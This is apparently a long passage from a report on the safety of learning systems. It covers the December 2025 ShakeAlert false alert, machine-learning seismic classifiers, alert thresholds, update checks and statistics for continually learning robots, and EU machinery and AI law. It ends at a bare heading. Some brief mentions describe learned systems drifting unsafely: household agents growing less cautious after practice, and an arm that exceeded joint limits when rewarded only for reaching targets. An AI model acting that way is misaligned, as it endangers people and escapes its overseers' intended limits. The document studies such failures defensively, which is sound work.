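On the morning of 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People received the alert through the MyShake app, the federal emergency system and their phones' operating systems. The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025) reports that California lawmakers demanded an explanation.

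The preliminary explanation appears in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). The processing centre had received misleading data from five seismometers:

| Seismometers | Cause of the false reading |
|---|---|
| Three | Malfunctioning communications between Reno and the processing centres |
| One | A fault in the seismometer |
| One | Local noise in a town or city |

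ShakeAlert normally needs signals from at least four stations before it sends an alert. This is an excellent safeguard if the stations fail independently. Suppose that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a false signal in a certain ten-second period. The chance that four particular stations all do so is

0.001⁴ = one in a trillion

Now suppose that three of them share a communications link, which has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault that sets off all three. Only one more false signal is necessary, so the chance becomes

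0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million

With these invented numbers, one shared link makes a false alert a million times more likely. Besides counting stations, the software should check whether their data arrived by the same route, and it could require a signal from at least one station on a different route.

USGS says that ShakeAlert has safeguards against signals like these but that they "proved insufficient". The agency is changing how the software recognises false signals while trying to keep alerts fast. USGS doesn't mention a learned model or a faulty update in its explanation, and a system whose software never changes can also fail in this way.

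### A learned classifier in real time

ShakeAlert's researchers have developed a machine-learning method for rejecting noise. In *Reliable Real-time Seismic Signal/Noise Discrimination with Machine Learning*, Meier, Ross and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks and simpler models to tell local earthquakes from other sudden signals. Their data consisted of 374,000 earthquake recordings from California and Japan and 946,000 noise recordings. Using about three seconds of a signal, the best networks recognised more than 99% of the earthquakes, and about 99.5% of the signals they classed as earthquakes were earthquakes.

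The second figure comes from a test in which half the recordings were earthquakes, but a real seismometer records far more noise. The noise recordings came from 941 days of monitoring in southern California, or about 1,000 a day. One classifier misclassified 0.48% of the noise in the test, which would mean about five false detections a day across all the stations. Meier and colleagues estimate one or two, counting only signals that an older program had also misclassified. That program made 184 such errors a day. Either estimate is a large improvement, and a false alert would still require several errors at nearly the same time.

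They also wrote that false detections at neighbouring stations would rarely coincide unless a signal shared across the region set off several stations together. A communications fault can also cause false detections at several stations at once.

Most of the remaining errors came from large, distant earthquakes, whose waves can resemble those of small local ones. Meier and colleagues had only 7,544 clear examples of these distant earthquakes, too few to train a deep network, so they trained a simpler model to catch them. It rejected about 95% of the distant earthquakes and kept 99.95% of the local ones.

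*Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier* (Lux, Henson and colleagues, 2024) describes mEPIC, a version of EPIC that uses one of these classifiers to reduce the number of false signals entering the program. mEPIC began running in real time in April 2023. The paper describes EPIC as part of the live ShakeAlert system but does not describe mEPIC that way. The USGS account of the Nevada alert does not mention mEPIC either, so it is unclear whether the classifier has ever affected a public alert.

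It is also unclear whether mEPIC would have stopped the Nevada alert. Some of the noise in its training data came from faulty instruments, which is promising, but all of the noise came from southern California. Meier and colleagues warn that performance may fall at stations with unusual kinds of noise, and they suggest retraining the classifier with recordings from such a station. Engineers could do this and then run the new version alongside the live one, much as researchers did with the speed limits on Interstate 24. Even a long trial would be a poor test of how the new version handles large earthquakes if few occurred during it.

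### Observatories where people have time to check

Early warning is only part of earthquake monitoring. Observatories also keep catalogues of where and when earthquakes happened. They can take minutes or days to compile these, which leaves time for people to correct the software's errors.

The US National Earthquake Information Center processes about 30,000 earthquakes a year. Software detects the waves and proposes a location and magnitude, then seismologists check the result before publishing it. In some places this can take 15 to 20 minutes for a moderate or large earthquake. When USGS researchers added deep learning to a copy of the system, the copy produced fewer false events and more accurate locations. With fewer mistakes to correct, the seismologists could have published sooner.

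*Toward False Event Detection and Quarry Blast versus Earthquake Discrimination* describes a French system that uses two learned classifiers. The first removes false events, such as random noise, and the second sorts the rest into earthquakes and quarry blasts. A person reviews an event only when the second classifier's confidence is low. Specialists also helped choose the signal features that the classifiers use.

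The first classifier caught more than 99% of false events. The second correctly labelled 95% of quarry blasts and 96% of earthquakes. After the manual review, fewer than 2% of the events in the final catalogue had the wrong label.

This is a good result for a modest amount of human work, but it does not include the earthquakes the first classifier missed. That classifier recognised only about 93% of real earthquakes, and reviewing the second classifier's output would not recover any that the first had discarded. Losing up to 7% of earthquakes may be acceptable for a catalogue of small ones, but it would be much more worrying in an early warning system.

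Asking people to review uncertain outputs also works only if the software reports low confidence when it is wrong. The main neural network that Meier and colleagues tested gave nearly every signal a probability close to 0 or 1, including some that it misclassified. A reviewer who looked only at the middle of the range would miss those errors. One remedy is to give reviewers a random sample of confident answers as well.

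In Switzerland, analysts have marked wave arrivals from scratch, even when software had already marked them. In *Advancing Operational Earthquake Monitoring at Local and Regional Scales*, Jozinović, Clinton and colleagues (2025) propose that analysts review the software's marks instead, and expect them to accept most of them. This would save a lot of time, but it could make analysts less careful, because agreeing with a mark is easier than making one. The Swiss service could measure this effect by having analysts mark a small share of earthquakes without seeing the software's marks.

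### Learning without labels, and robots at sea

Some seismic models learn from unlabelled recordings. SeisLM, a research model from 2024, learns general patterns from them and then trains on labelled examples for a particular job, such as finding the moment when a wave arrives. In an earlier example, from the study by Meier and colleagues, one network learned to generate realistic P waves while another learned to tell them from real ones. The researchers then froze part of the second network and used it to recognise earthquakes. In both cases the unlabelled learning took place before use, so engineers could test a fixed version.

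Even labelled data may have had little human review. Rather than having a person review nearly a million recordings, Meier and colleagues classed a signal as noise if it came more than two minutes before or after any earthquake in the official catalogue. When they examined earthquakes that the networks seemed to have missed, they found that in many cases the label was wrong and the networks were right. A system that kept retraining on such labels without review could learn to repeat the catalogue's mistakes.

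Stogaitis writes that Google's system is "constantly learning and improving". His examples involve evaluating past earthquakes and user feedback, and researchers made and tested the correction after Türkiye. This sounds like engineers periodically retraining or redesigning the system. Google has not described an alert algorithm that changes itself between releases.

Mobile robots have a small role in seismology. Floats called MERMAIDs drift deep in the ocean and detect earthquakes with underwater microphones. When a float records a likely earthquake, it rises to the surface and sends the data by satellite. The floats cover areas where seismometers are scarce, but they surface far too slowly to help with early warning.

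### When is an alert worth sending?

An alert system has to act on a probability, because if it waits until damaging shaking is certain, the shaking will already have arrived. Minson describes the choice as weighing the cost of acting against the cost of the damage that acting would prevent.

Let p be the probability of damaging shaking at a particular place. Let C be the cost of responding to an alert, which people pay even if it turns out to be false, and let L be the loss that a timely response would prevent. Responding saves p × L on average, so an alert is worth sending when

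p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

The table applies this rule to a school and a railway. All the amounts are invented.

| Who responds, and how | C | L | Alert when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| School: pupils get under their desks | $1,000 | $50,000 | 2% |
| Railway: all trains brake | $40,000 | $8 million | 0.5% |
| Railway, if the alert comes too late for most trains to slow down | $40,000 | $800,000 | 5% |
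| School, if false alerts also reduce trust | $5,000 | $50,000 | 10% |

If the probability is 1%, the railway should stop its trains and the school should continue the lesson. Braking is more disruptive than interrupting a lesson, but a derailment would do so much harm that the railway should act on weaker evidence than the school.

The third row shows the effect of waiting for a few more seconds of data. The estimate of p improves, but an alert can then prevent less damage, so the railway's threshold rises from 0.5% to 5%. By the time the probability passes 5%, the trains may have no time left to slow down.

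Low thresholds mean many false alerts. An alert sent when the probability of shaking is exactly 2% will be false 49 times out of 50. Pupils who have repeatedly taken cover under their desks for false alerts may be slow to do it when the building does shake. The last row adds $4,000 for this loss of trust, which raises the school's threshold fivefold. Nobody knows the right amount, but 79% of respondents to Google's survey who received an alert and felt no shaking still found it very helpful, which suggests that people are fairly tolerant of false alerts.

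A seismologist can estimate p, but C and L depend on what people value. Someone has to decide how many minutes of lost lessons are worth one avoided head injury. The people who bear the losses from an alert may also not be the people it protects. A railway company pays for the delay when its trains stop, while its passengers suffer most of the injuries if the trains keep running. If the company alone chose the threshold and counted only its own losses, it would probably set the threshold too high.

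The threshold is harder to choose for a public phone alert because everyone in an area gets the same alert. A threshold that suits a pupil beside a desk may not suit a surgeon mid-operation or a driver on a fast road. A false alert can also reduce trust in later warnings, including ShakeAlert's, which Android phones deliver in California, Oregon and Washington. Users there who turn off earthquake alerts after a false one may miss the next real one. These are reasons for public authorities to help set the threshold and publish it, even where a private company runs the system.

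Training could also shift the threshold without anyone deciding to change it. If engineers tuned the alerts to raise survey ratings, they would be relying on answers only from people who had received an alert. The ratings would include the many who didn't mind an unnecessary alert but leave out anyone who should have been alerted but wasn't.

The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of p. At an estimated magnitude of 4.9, the calculated chance of damaging shaking 150 km away would have been close to zero, so a lower threshold would have done almost nothing for most of the ten million people in Türkiye who needed to wake up.

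## Testing a learned change before robots receive it

An update check has to find faults like Waymo's before they reach the machines in use. The most detailed proposal for robots is a September 2026 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, which describes five layers of protection for humanoids that keep learning. Four already exist in some form. But serious injuries are rare, so showing that a new version causes few of them takes many hours of use. A large fleet can collect those hours in days, while a small one would need years.

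### Five layers of protection

The cheapest tests come first, so that an update that changes too much fails before anyone spends time simulating it.

1. **A limit on the size of each change.** An update may move the policy, or another part of the robot's state, only a certain distance from the current version. If the update turns out to be harmful, people have a better chance of noticing and reversing it. The limit can tighten when the effects are hard to predict. After a gripper replacement, for example, the robot might make only small corrections to its grasp until it has more experience with the new hand.
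2. **A test in simulation or a learned world model.** The candidate version runs there before it controls a real robot. The test becomes less reliable as the robot's joints wear, unless engineers update the simulated body too.
3. **No loss on protected safety skills.** Engineers list skills that must not get worse, such as slowing down near a child. An update that harms any of them fails, however much it improves the rest.
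4. **A check against the operator's intent.** This matters most when a robot writes its own goals or scores, because no person may have read them.
5. **Human power to pause and roll back.** People can stop the learning, restore a known version or lock certain parts, such as a tested walking controller. This is the only layer that still works after robots have received the update.

Nguyen and colleagues also want a physical safeguard in case all five fail. Their example is SafeFall, which predicts when a humanoid can no longer avoid falling and switches to a policy that softens the impact. Its designers tested it on a full-size robot. It protects the robot's vulnerable parts but does not protect a person underneath.

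### Which layers exist in working systems

Limits on the size of a learned change are common, partly because many recent systems put what they learn into small add-on modules and leave the main weights unchanged. Simulation tests are also common, and Waymo uses them for every release. Pausing or rolling back a change depends more on an organisation's willingness than on new technology.

Checks of intent are less developed. Robots can learn preferences from human feedback, but the survey's automated example, ShieldAgent, supervises software agents. It turns written policies into rules that a program can check. Its recall was 90.1%, so it missed about one violation in ten. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a similar tool could turn robot safety standards into tests for updates.

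They found no humanoid system that enforces the rule on protected skills. The closest working method is *SafeAdapt*, which confines retraining to weights that keep the policy safe on its original task. In one of its ice-grid tests, the researchers retrained a program on a grid with the holes in different places, then returned it to the original grid.

| Retraining method | Dangerous squares where it still chose a safe move | Complete runs without an unsafe move |
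|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

The difference between the columns matters when designing an update check, because one bad choice on a route the program often takes can ruin most of its runs. A score of 94% on protected situations may therefore be much worse than it looks.

The method needs a complete list of situations, with the unsafe actions marked in each. Engineers can write this list for a grid with 16 squares but not for a kitchen.

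### Four measures of a robot that keeps changing

A single test score shows how well a robot performs now, but not how much performance it lost along the way. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose four measures that track a robot's performance over many updates. In the invented example below, a robot updates once a week and succeeds at 90% of its chores until a worn gripper reduces this to 60%. The rate rises to 75% the next week and 86% the week after.

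| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate | 1 ÷ number of updates needed to regain nearly all of the earlier performance | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, if "nearly all" means 95% |
| Forgetting rate | Average drop from the best past score, over all mastered skills | One of five skills falls by 20 points: 20 ÷ 5 = 4 points |
| Transient cost | Sum of the shortfalls during recovery | 30 + 15 + 4 = 49 points |
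| Safety-regression rate | Share of update steps at which the robot is outside its permitted limits | 2 of 50 steps: 4% |

The formula for the safety-regression rate is

σ(T) = (1 ÷ T) × Σ 1[s(t) is not in C(t)]

T is the number of update steps, and s(t) is the robot's state at step t, including its policy, memory and body settings. C(t) is the set of states that meet all the safety requirements at that step. The term in brackets is 1 when the robot's state is outside that set and 0 when it is inside.

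This rate treats all violations alike, so moving an arm slightly too fast counts as much as no longer avoiding children. The same requirements also decide which updates a robot may receive, so the rate could be zero only because evaluators reused the tests from the update check, which every accepted version has already passed. Evaluators therefore need separate tests.

The forgetting rate is an average, so if a robot with 100 skills completely lost one, such as stopping for a person on the stairs, the rate would be only one percentage point. No benchmark yet applies all four measures to a humanoid whose home and body both change, but Nguyen and colleagues think researchers could build one from existing simulators and datasets.

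### How a control barrier function limits actions

A robot can also cause harm while it is practising, before there is a finished version to test. One way to prevent this is a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the robot is from a forbidden state. A filter uses it to correct commands that would approach that state too quickly. For a robot near a person, the function could be

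h = distance to the person − safety margin

The robot is safe as long as h is not negative. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α sets how quickly the robot may use up the remaining distance. If α is 2 per second, a robot with a metre to spare may approach at up to 2 metres per second. With 10 centimetres to spare, the limit is 0.2 metres per second, and at the margin it is zero. The filter leaves permitted commands alone and replaces any other with the nearest permitted one. In theory the robot never crosses the margin, but only if it measures the distance correctly, predicts how the person will move and can brake as quickly as the formula requires.

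In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They also tried a score that penalised commands the filter would have corrected.

| Training method | Success with the filter on | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | – | 51.4% |
| Safety score only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
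| Filter and safety score | 99.0% | 92.7% |

With the filter removed, the policy that had trained with only the filter did worse than a policy that had never had one, apparently because it had come to depend on the filter's corrections. A manufacturer that removes or loosens a safety guard therefore has to test the policy again, even if the policy has not changed.

Some developers remove the filter. Yang and colleagues ran a humanoid without one after training, and it still avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. *HULK* (2026) also removes the filter from its humanoid controller before use, and acknowledges that the resulting policy does not inherit the theoretical guarantee.

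Keeping the filter on helps, but real robots don't match the theory exactly. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) used a filter on two robots to limit joint position, speed and force and to prevent self-collision. It eliminated violations on a robot arm. On a humanoid, it reduced them from 10.04 to 0.80 a second, although there had been none in simulation. The researchers attribute the remaining violations partly to a delay in estimating outside forces when a foot hits the ground.

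### A robot arm that learned with fewer accidents

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) let a real robot arm learn by trial and error to plug a USB connector into a computer motherboard. Unsafe events included pressing too hard and entering forbidden areas of the board.

Before each movement, a network estimated the risk of a later violation and how much evidence supported that estimate. If the risk was too high or there was too little evidence, a recovery policy moved the arm somewhere safer. People had taught the recovery policy by teleoperating the arm through 200 recoveries, because learning by trial and error could have caused damage.

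| Protection during learning | Unsafe events per three-hour session | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 71% |
| Step in when the estimated risk is high | 32 | 66% |
| Also step in when the evidence is thin | 15 | 83% |

These are averages over three sessions for each method. The full method was the safest and produced the best policy, so protection need not slow learning. But it still had 15 unsafe events in three hours, or one every 12 minutes, which would be unacceptable near a child.

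The network was also less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. It flagged 82% of unsafe attempts in the original set-up but only 57% when the researchers added distracting objects or moved the cable. So a learned protection like this can't replace a fixed safety guard.

Results also depend on what the score rewards. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) took a policy trained in simulation and kept training it on a real arm. When the score rewarded only closeness to a target, the arm learned to speed up, overshoot and exceed its joint limits. Adding a safety cost corrected this, though the arm then approached some targets more slowly or kept away from them. In a separate grasping task, the safer method raised success from 20% to 60% and eliminated collisions in the final tests. These figures are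 encouraging but imprecise because they come from only five training runs.

### What a run of successes can prove

Suppose a robot fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

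Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 120 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 120, or 2.5%.

With two failures, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3. The phone-packing policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, which gives an observed failure rate of 1.7% and an upper bound of about 5.2%. At that upper bound, a robot doing ten chores a day would fail about once every two days.

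The same rule works for injuries per hour:

highest plausible injury rate = 3 ÷ hours without an injury

At about four minutes each, 120 phone-packing trials take around eight hours. Even if nobody gets hurt, the trials alone can't rule out an average of one serious injury every 2.7 hours, though nobody thinks the robots are that dangerous.

### How often a fleet can justify an update

To show that a robot causes fewer than one serious injury per 100,000 hours, a company needs about 300,000 hours of use without such an injury. If every update counts as a new system, the company must repeat those hours for each version. The table assumes that each robot works three hours a day.

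| Robots running the same version | Time needed | Most updates the fleet can justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 274 years | None in practice |
| 100 | 1,000 days | One every 2.7 years |
| 1,000 | 100 days | Three or four a year |
| 10,000 | 10 days | About 36 a year |

The first row gives the strongest argument against letting a single robot learn without restrictions. A robot that changes its own policy at home has no other robots running the same version, so it can never collect enough evidence by itself. Continual fleet learning has a similar problem if it replaces the policy every few minutes.

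The target is not especially strict, since one serious injury per 100,000 hours would mean about 110 a year in a fleet of 10,000 robots. Lowering the target tenfold would require 100 days of testing for each version instead of ten.

A fairly safe version could also fail the test. If its true injury rate were half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 hours without an injury. One injury raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 16 days for the largest fleet in the table, but it doesn't prove that the version is too dangerous.

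### When the calculation is too optimistic

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, and robots that share a policy may all fail for the same reason. Even the 120 trials are less independent than they seem, because two robots did 60 each. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (trials per robot − 1) × correlation

If results on the same robot had a correlation of just 0.05, the 120 trials would be equivalent to about 30 independent ones. A perfect score would then give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 10% instead of 2.5%.

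Conditions also have to stay the same. A ten-day trial in June doesn't test robots on icy doorsteps, however many take part. A robot with a growing memory may itself change during the trial. Household agents became less cautious after practising harmless chores, even though their weights stayed the same, so a count that restarts only with official updates would miss such a change.

Finally, the company has to hear about every serious injury. If it learns of only a fraction of them, then

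hours needed = 300,000 ÷ fraction reported

The largest fleet needs a 20-day test if half of incidents are reported, and a 100-day test if a tenth are. Reports can also come too late, because a ten-day test can end before a hospital or an owner contacts the manufacturer.

### Near misses and simulation

Companies could get evidence sooner by counting near misses, such as a robot stopping just short of a child. If there were 1,000 near misses for every serious injury, one injury per 100,000 hours would correspond to one near miss per 100 hours. A company would then need only 300 hours without a near miss, which 100 robots could collect in a day.

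Near misses can be used to estimate serious injuries only if the update leaves the ratio between them unchanged. An updated robot might bump into furniture less often but carry boiling water more carelessly, so that near misses fall while serious burns rise. A sudden increase in near misses is therefore a good reason to pause an update, but a low count is a weaker reason to approve one, because it doesn't prove that serious injuries are equally rare.

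Simulation can provide millions of hours of testing overnight and include accidents that nobody should stage with a real child. But the rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of the simulated robot only. The real robot may behave very differently, as did the humanoid that had no violations in simulation but 0.80 per second in reality. A failure in simulation is usually enough reason to reject or investigate an update, while a pass justifies a careful trial on real robots.

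*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same limit for mathematical guarantees. Its method bounds safety violations throughout training if the starting policy is safe. The researchers trained policies in simulation, then ran the finished ones on a humanoid and a small drone, so the guarantee for the training period does not cover a robot that keeps learning in someone's home.

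### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a few robots first and expands only if the results are good. For a fleet of 10,000, the stages could look like this:

| Robots with the new version | Days | Total hours by the end | Highest plausible injury rate if there are none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 10 | 33,000 | 1 per 11,000 hours |
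| 10,000 | 9 | 303,000 | 1 per 101,000 hours |

This takes 29 days instead of ten, which reduces the maximum from about 36 updates a year to 12, but it exposes far fewer people to a bad update. If a new version caused one serious injury per 1,000 hours, releasing it to the whole fleet would injure about 30 people on the first day. The staged release would injure about three people in the first ten days, with a 95% chance of at least one injury before the company expanded to 1,000 robots.

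A small first group can miss faults that appear only in unusual situations. The first homes also need to resemble the rest. If they all belong to employees without young children, ten days without a problem are little evidence that the change will work safely for families.

Rolling back an update limits the harm once a fault appears and returns the fleet to a version with a longer safety record. The company should decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback, because a team that has spent months on an update may be reluctant to withdraw it. The company also has to restore the memory saved with the earlier version, because nobody has tested that version with the notes the robots have made since.

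### Small changes and earlier evidence

Treating every update as a new system is too strict for some changes. If a company corrects the colour of a warning light, it hardly needs another 300,000 hours. It is harder to judge how much of the earlier record still applies after a small change to the policy.

Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, tried small changes on a four-legged robot. They froze a policy that had learned in simulation and trained a small add-on beside it, with about 1% as many adjustable numbers. The output of each layer is

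output = frozen weights × input + add-on × input

Setting the add-on to zero restores the original policy exactly, so this kind of change is easy to reverse. A recovery policy also took over when the robot was about to leave its safe range. Training for a jump involved an average of 69 falls and other failures with full retraining and no recovery policy, compared with 2 when the add-on and recovery policy were used together. For trotting, the average dropped from 14.25 to zero. The paper does not specify whether these counts come from simulation or the real robot.

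A small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. In the ice-grid test, the program was still unsafe in 40% of its runs despite a penalty on changing important weights. Being able to undo a change helps after a fault appears, but doesn't make the fault less likely.

Conservative Bayesian inference uses the earlier record more carefully. An assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, such as being 90% confident that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. The calculation then covers every set of starting assumptions that fits those beliefs and uses the most pessimistic result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how researchers have applied this approach to a system that replaces an older one. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference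 Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure.

This could reduce the hours an update needs, but the 90% must be based on evidence. An engineer's feeling that a change is minor is poor evidence, since Waymo's August release presumably seemed safe to the people who approved it. Tests of protected skills would be better.

A fixed safety guard gives the company a stronger reason to carry over evidence from before an update, just as it could spare a robot new certification tests. If a grip-force controller has prevented crushed fingers, that record still counts after the policy changes, as long as the new policy doesn't push against the force limit in new ways. The company would still have to start a new count for burns if the update changed how the robot carries hot pans.

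## European law on machines that keep learning

European law allows a machine to keep learning after it is sold. The Machinery Regulation limits what it may learn, the AI Act adds requirements for uses classified as high-risk, and the Product Liability Directive determines who compensates an injured person. Most of these rules have not yet taken effect, so courts have not been able to apply them to a learning robot.

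A home robot that teaches itself to handle kitchen knives is a useful test of how the European laws fit together. Suppose it arrives able to clear a table but not to touch anything sharp. It records its owner loading the dishwasher, trains on the recordings overnight, and by morning can carry a knife across the kitchen. Nobody at the company has reviewed the change. A week later, the robot turns around while holding a knife and cuts a visitor's arm.

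| Rules | Date they start to apply |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive, for products marketed from then on | 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses on its own list, such as road traffic | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| New AI requirements inside the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

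The last three dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation in July 2026. Its stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards arrived late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

### Is a home robot machinery?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers powered assemblies with moving parts, a description that fits home robots well. But it excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. Its introductory recitals give the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi.

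It is unclear whether a humanoid is a household appliance in this sense, since unlike a washing machine, it walks among people and does many jobs. Compliance Gate's *List of Products covered by the Machinery Regulation*, a commercial guide, classes service robots as machinery and matches them with the standard ISO 13482.

If the robot were an appliance, none of the Machinery Regulation's limits on learning would apply to it. The AI Act could still apply through the Radio Equipment Directive, which the law firm William Fry lists among the product laws that the Act builds on. But the robot would be high-risk only if that directive required an outside body to assess it, and manufacturers can generally assess the physical safety of radio equipment themselves. Under the July 2026 amendment, an outside assessment required solely for other risks, such as radio interference, no longer makes a product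 high-risk.

If a walking robot counts as an appliance, it would be covered mainly by the General Product Safety Regulation, which requires companies to consider a product's learning functions when they judge its safety but sets no specific limits on those functions. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the strictest rules by calling the robot an appliance, and the authorities should settle whether it is one before many such robots are on sale. People are much better protected from the robot with the knife if it counts as machinery, so this section will assume that it does.

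### What "self-evolving" means

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for a short list of products, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The same requirement applies to learned systems that are built into a machine and perform a safety function, meaning a function that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase it.

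The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out, but some cases are clear. An outside body must assess a network that keeps training in the customer's home if the robot relies on it to recognise people nearby and stop in time. A fixed controller that caps the speed of the robot's arm needs no such assessment, because the recitals exempt software that cannot learn and only carries out programmed functions.

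The definition is hard to apply to a network that learned to recognise people before release and was then frozen. Such a network can no longer evolve, which is a good reason to exclude it from the definition. But the recitals justify outside assessment by the opacity of these systems and their dependence on data, and freezing a network changes neither. Since many manufacturers will prefer frozen networks for safety functions, this gap in the definition affects more products than the case of a machine that learns overnight.

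The assessment also covers only the system that ensures safety. If a fixed guard protects people from the knife, the policy that moves the knife can keep learning without outside examination. This gives manufacturers a welcome incentive to build fixed guards, but also a reason to describe a learned person detector as a convenience feature so that it avoids assessment.

A manufacturer that needs an outside assessment can choose among three procedures:

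- **Type-examination.** A notified body, an organisation authorised to check products, examines a sample design. The manufacturer then ensures that every machine matches it. This suits a frozen policy but not a robot that differs from the sample after a week.
- **Full quality assurance.** The notified body approves the manufacturer's system for designing, making and testing its products. This is the best fit for frequent updates, because the body can examine the update check itself.
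- **Unit verification.** The notified body examines each machine. That is practical for a single large machine but hardly for 10,000 robots, and each result would go out of date as the robot learned.

### Limits on what a machine may learn

The Machinery Regulation also sets requirements for control systems, whoever assesses them. Several deal directly with learning.

| Requirement | What it means for the robot with the knife |
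|---|---|
| The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | If the task excludes sharp objects, learning must not add them |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while it learns | Overnight training must not raise the speed limit near people |
| It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe | Someone must be able to remove the knife skill |
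| Software-based safety systems must record data on their decisions, and the data must last a year | The record should show why the robot judged the way to be clear |
| A log must cover each version of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years | Investigators can identify the guard that was running that day |

The ban on hazardous changes is the closest European law comes to requiring that some parts of a robot stay fixed. It covers any setting or rule that could lead to danger, not just the safety guard. The wording is strict, but where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective in full, the Regulation requires only that the design come as close as possible.

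The record-keeping rules are the weaker part. The five-year log covers software that someone uploads, but the robot learned the knife skill by itself. A separate requirement to collect evidence of changes to installed software or its configuration might cover new weights. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a written note such as "the owner likes knives in the top drawer", although such notes alone made the simulated household agents less safe.

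The decision data and the version log also serve only to prove compliance when a national authority asks for them. The injured visitor has no right to see them under this Regulation and would have to rely on liability rules.

### When a learned change requires a new assessment

In its initial risk assessment, a manufacturer must cover the hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. The recitals extend this to software updates that the manufacturer already foresees. A company that sells a robot able to learn new chores must therefore consider which chores it might learn.

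Under the Machinery Regulation, a later change is a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment, only if all of the following are true:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. The machine consequently needs new guards that involve changing its safety control system, or new measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

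The third condition makes the test narrow. If a robot learns to carry knives and its existing guard protects adequately against sharp objects, the change is not a substantial modification. This is sensible when the guard works, but somebody has to check that it does.

Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, except for a private owner who modifies a machine for personal use. This rule assumes that a person or company made the change. When a robot changes itself, the manufacturer is the obvious party to hold responsible, because it designed the learning process, but the Regulation does not state this. Regardless of who is responsible for the change, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its robots no longer comply must correct, withdraw or recall them, and must inform the authorities immediately if they are dangerous.

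The manufacturer can fulfil that duty only if it finds out what the robot has learned. When the learning happens on a single machine, the manufacturer may not hear about the knife skill until the visitor's lawyer contacts it.

### The AI Act and its treatment of planned changes

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has specific rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Article 43 exempts a change from a new assessment if the provider, the company responsible for the system, planned it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will continue to comply. A good description would go beyond "the robot will learn new objects" and list the kinds of object, the greatest permitted speed and force for each, and the tests that a new skill must pass before the robot uses it.

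Article 15 requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the inputs for its later learning. For example, a robot might leave knives at the edge of the worktop, record them there the next day and learn that they belong there.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it safely. This helps when someone sees a robot turning with a knife in its grip. But the article does not require a person to approve each thing the system learns, and owners can't oversee training that runs while they are asleep.

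These articles no longer apply directly to machinery. Lawmakers wanted to avoid overlapping rules, so the July 2026 amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act does not apply. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect Articles 8 to 15, which include human oversight and feedback loops, and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

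The Commission does not have to reproduce Article 43 of the AI Act, so the Machinery Regulation's test for a substantial modification still seems to apply to machinery. The AI Act's test is stricter. It requires a new assessment when an unplanned change affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, even if no new guard is necessary. A robot that learns to carry knives could therefore count as substantially modified under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

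A robot sold in February 2027 will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation's limits on learning, but the added AI requirements may not apply until August 2028, 18 months later.

### Speed signs are on the high-risk list, earthquake alerts are not

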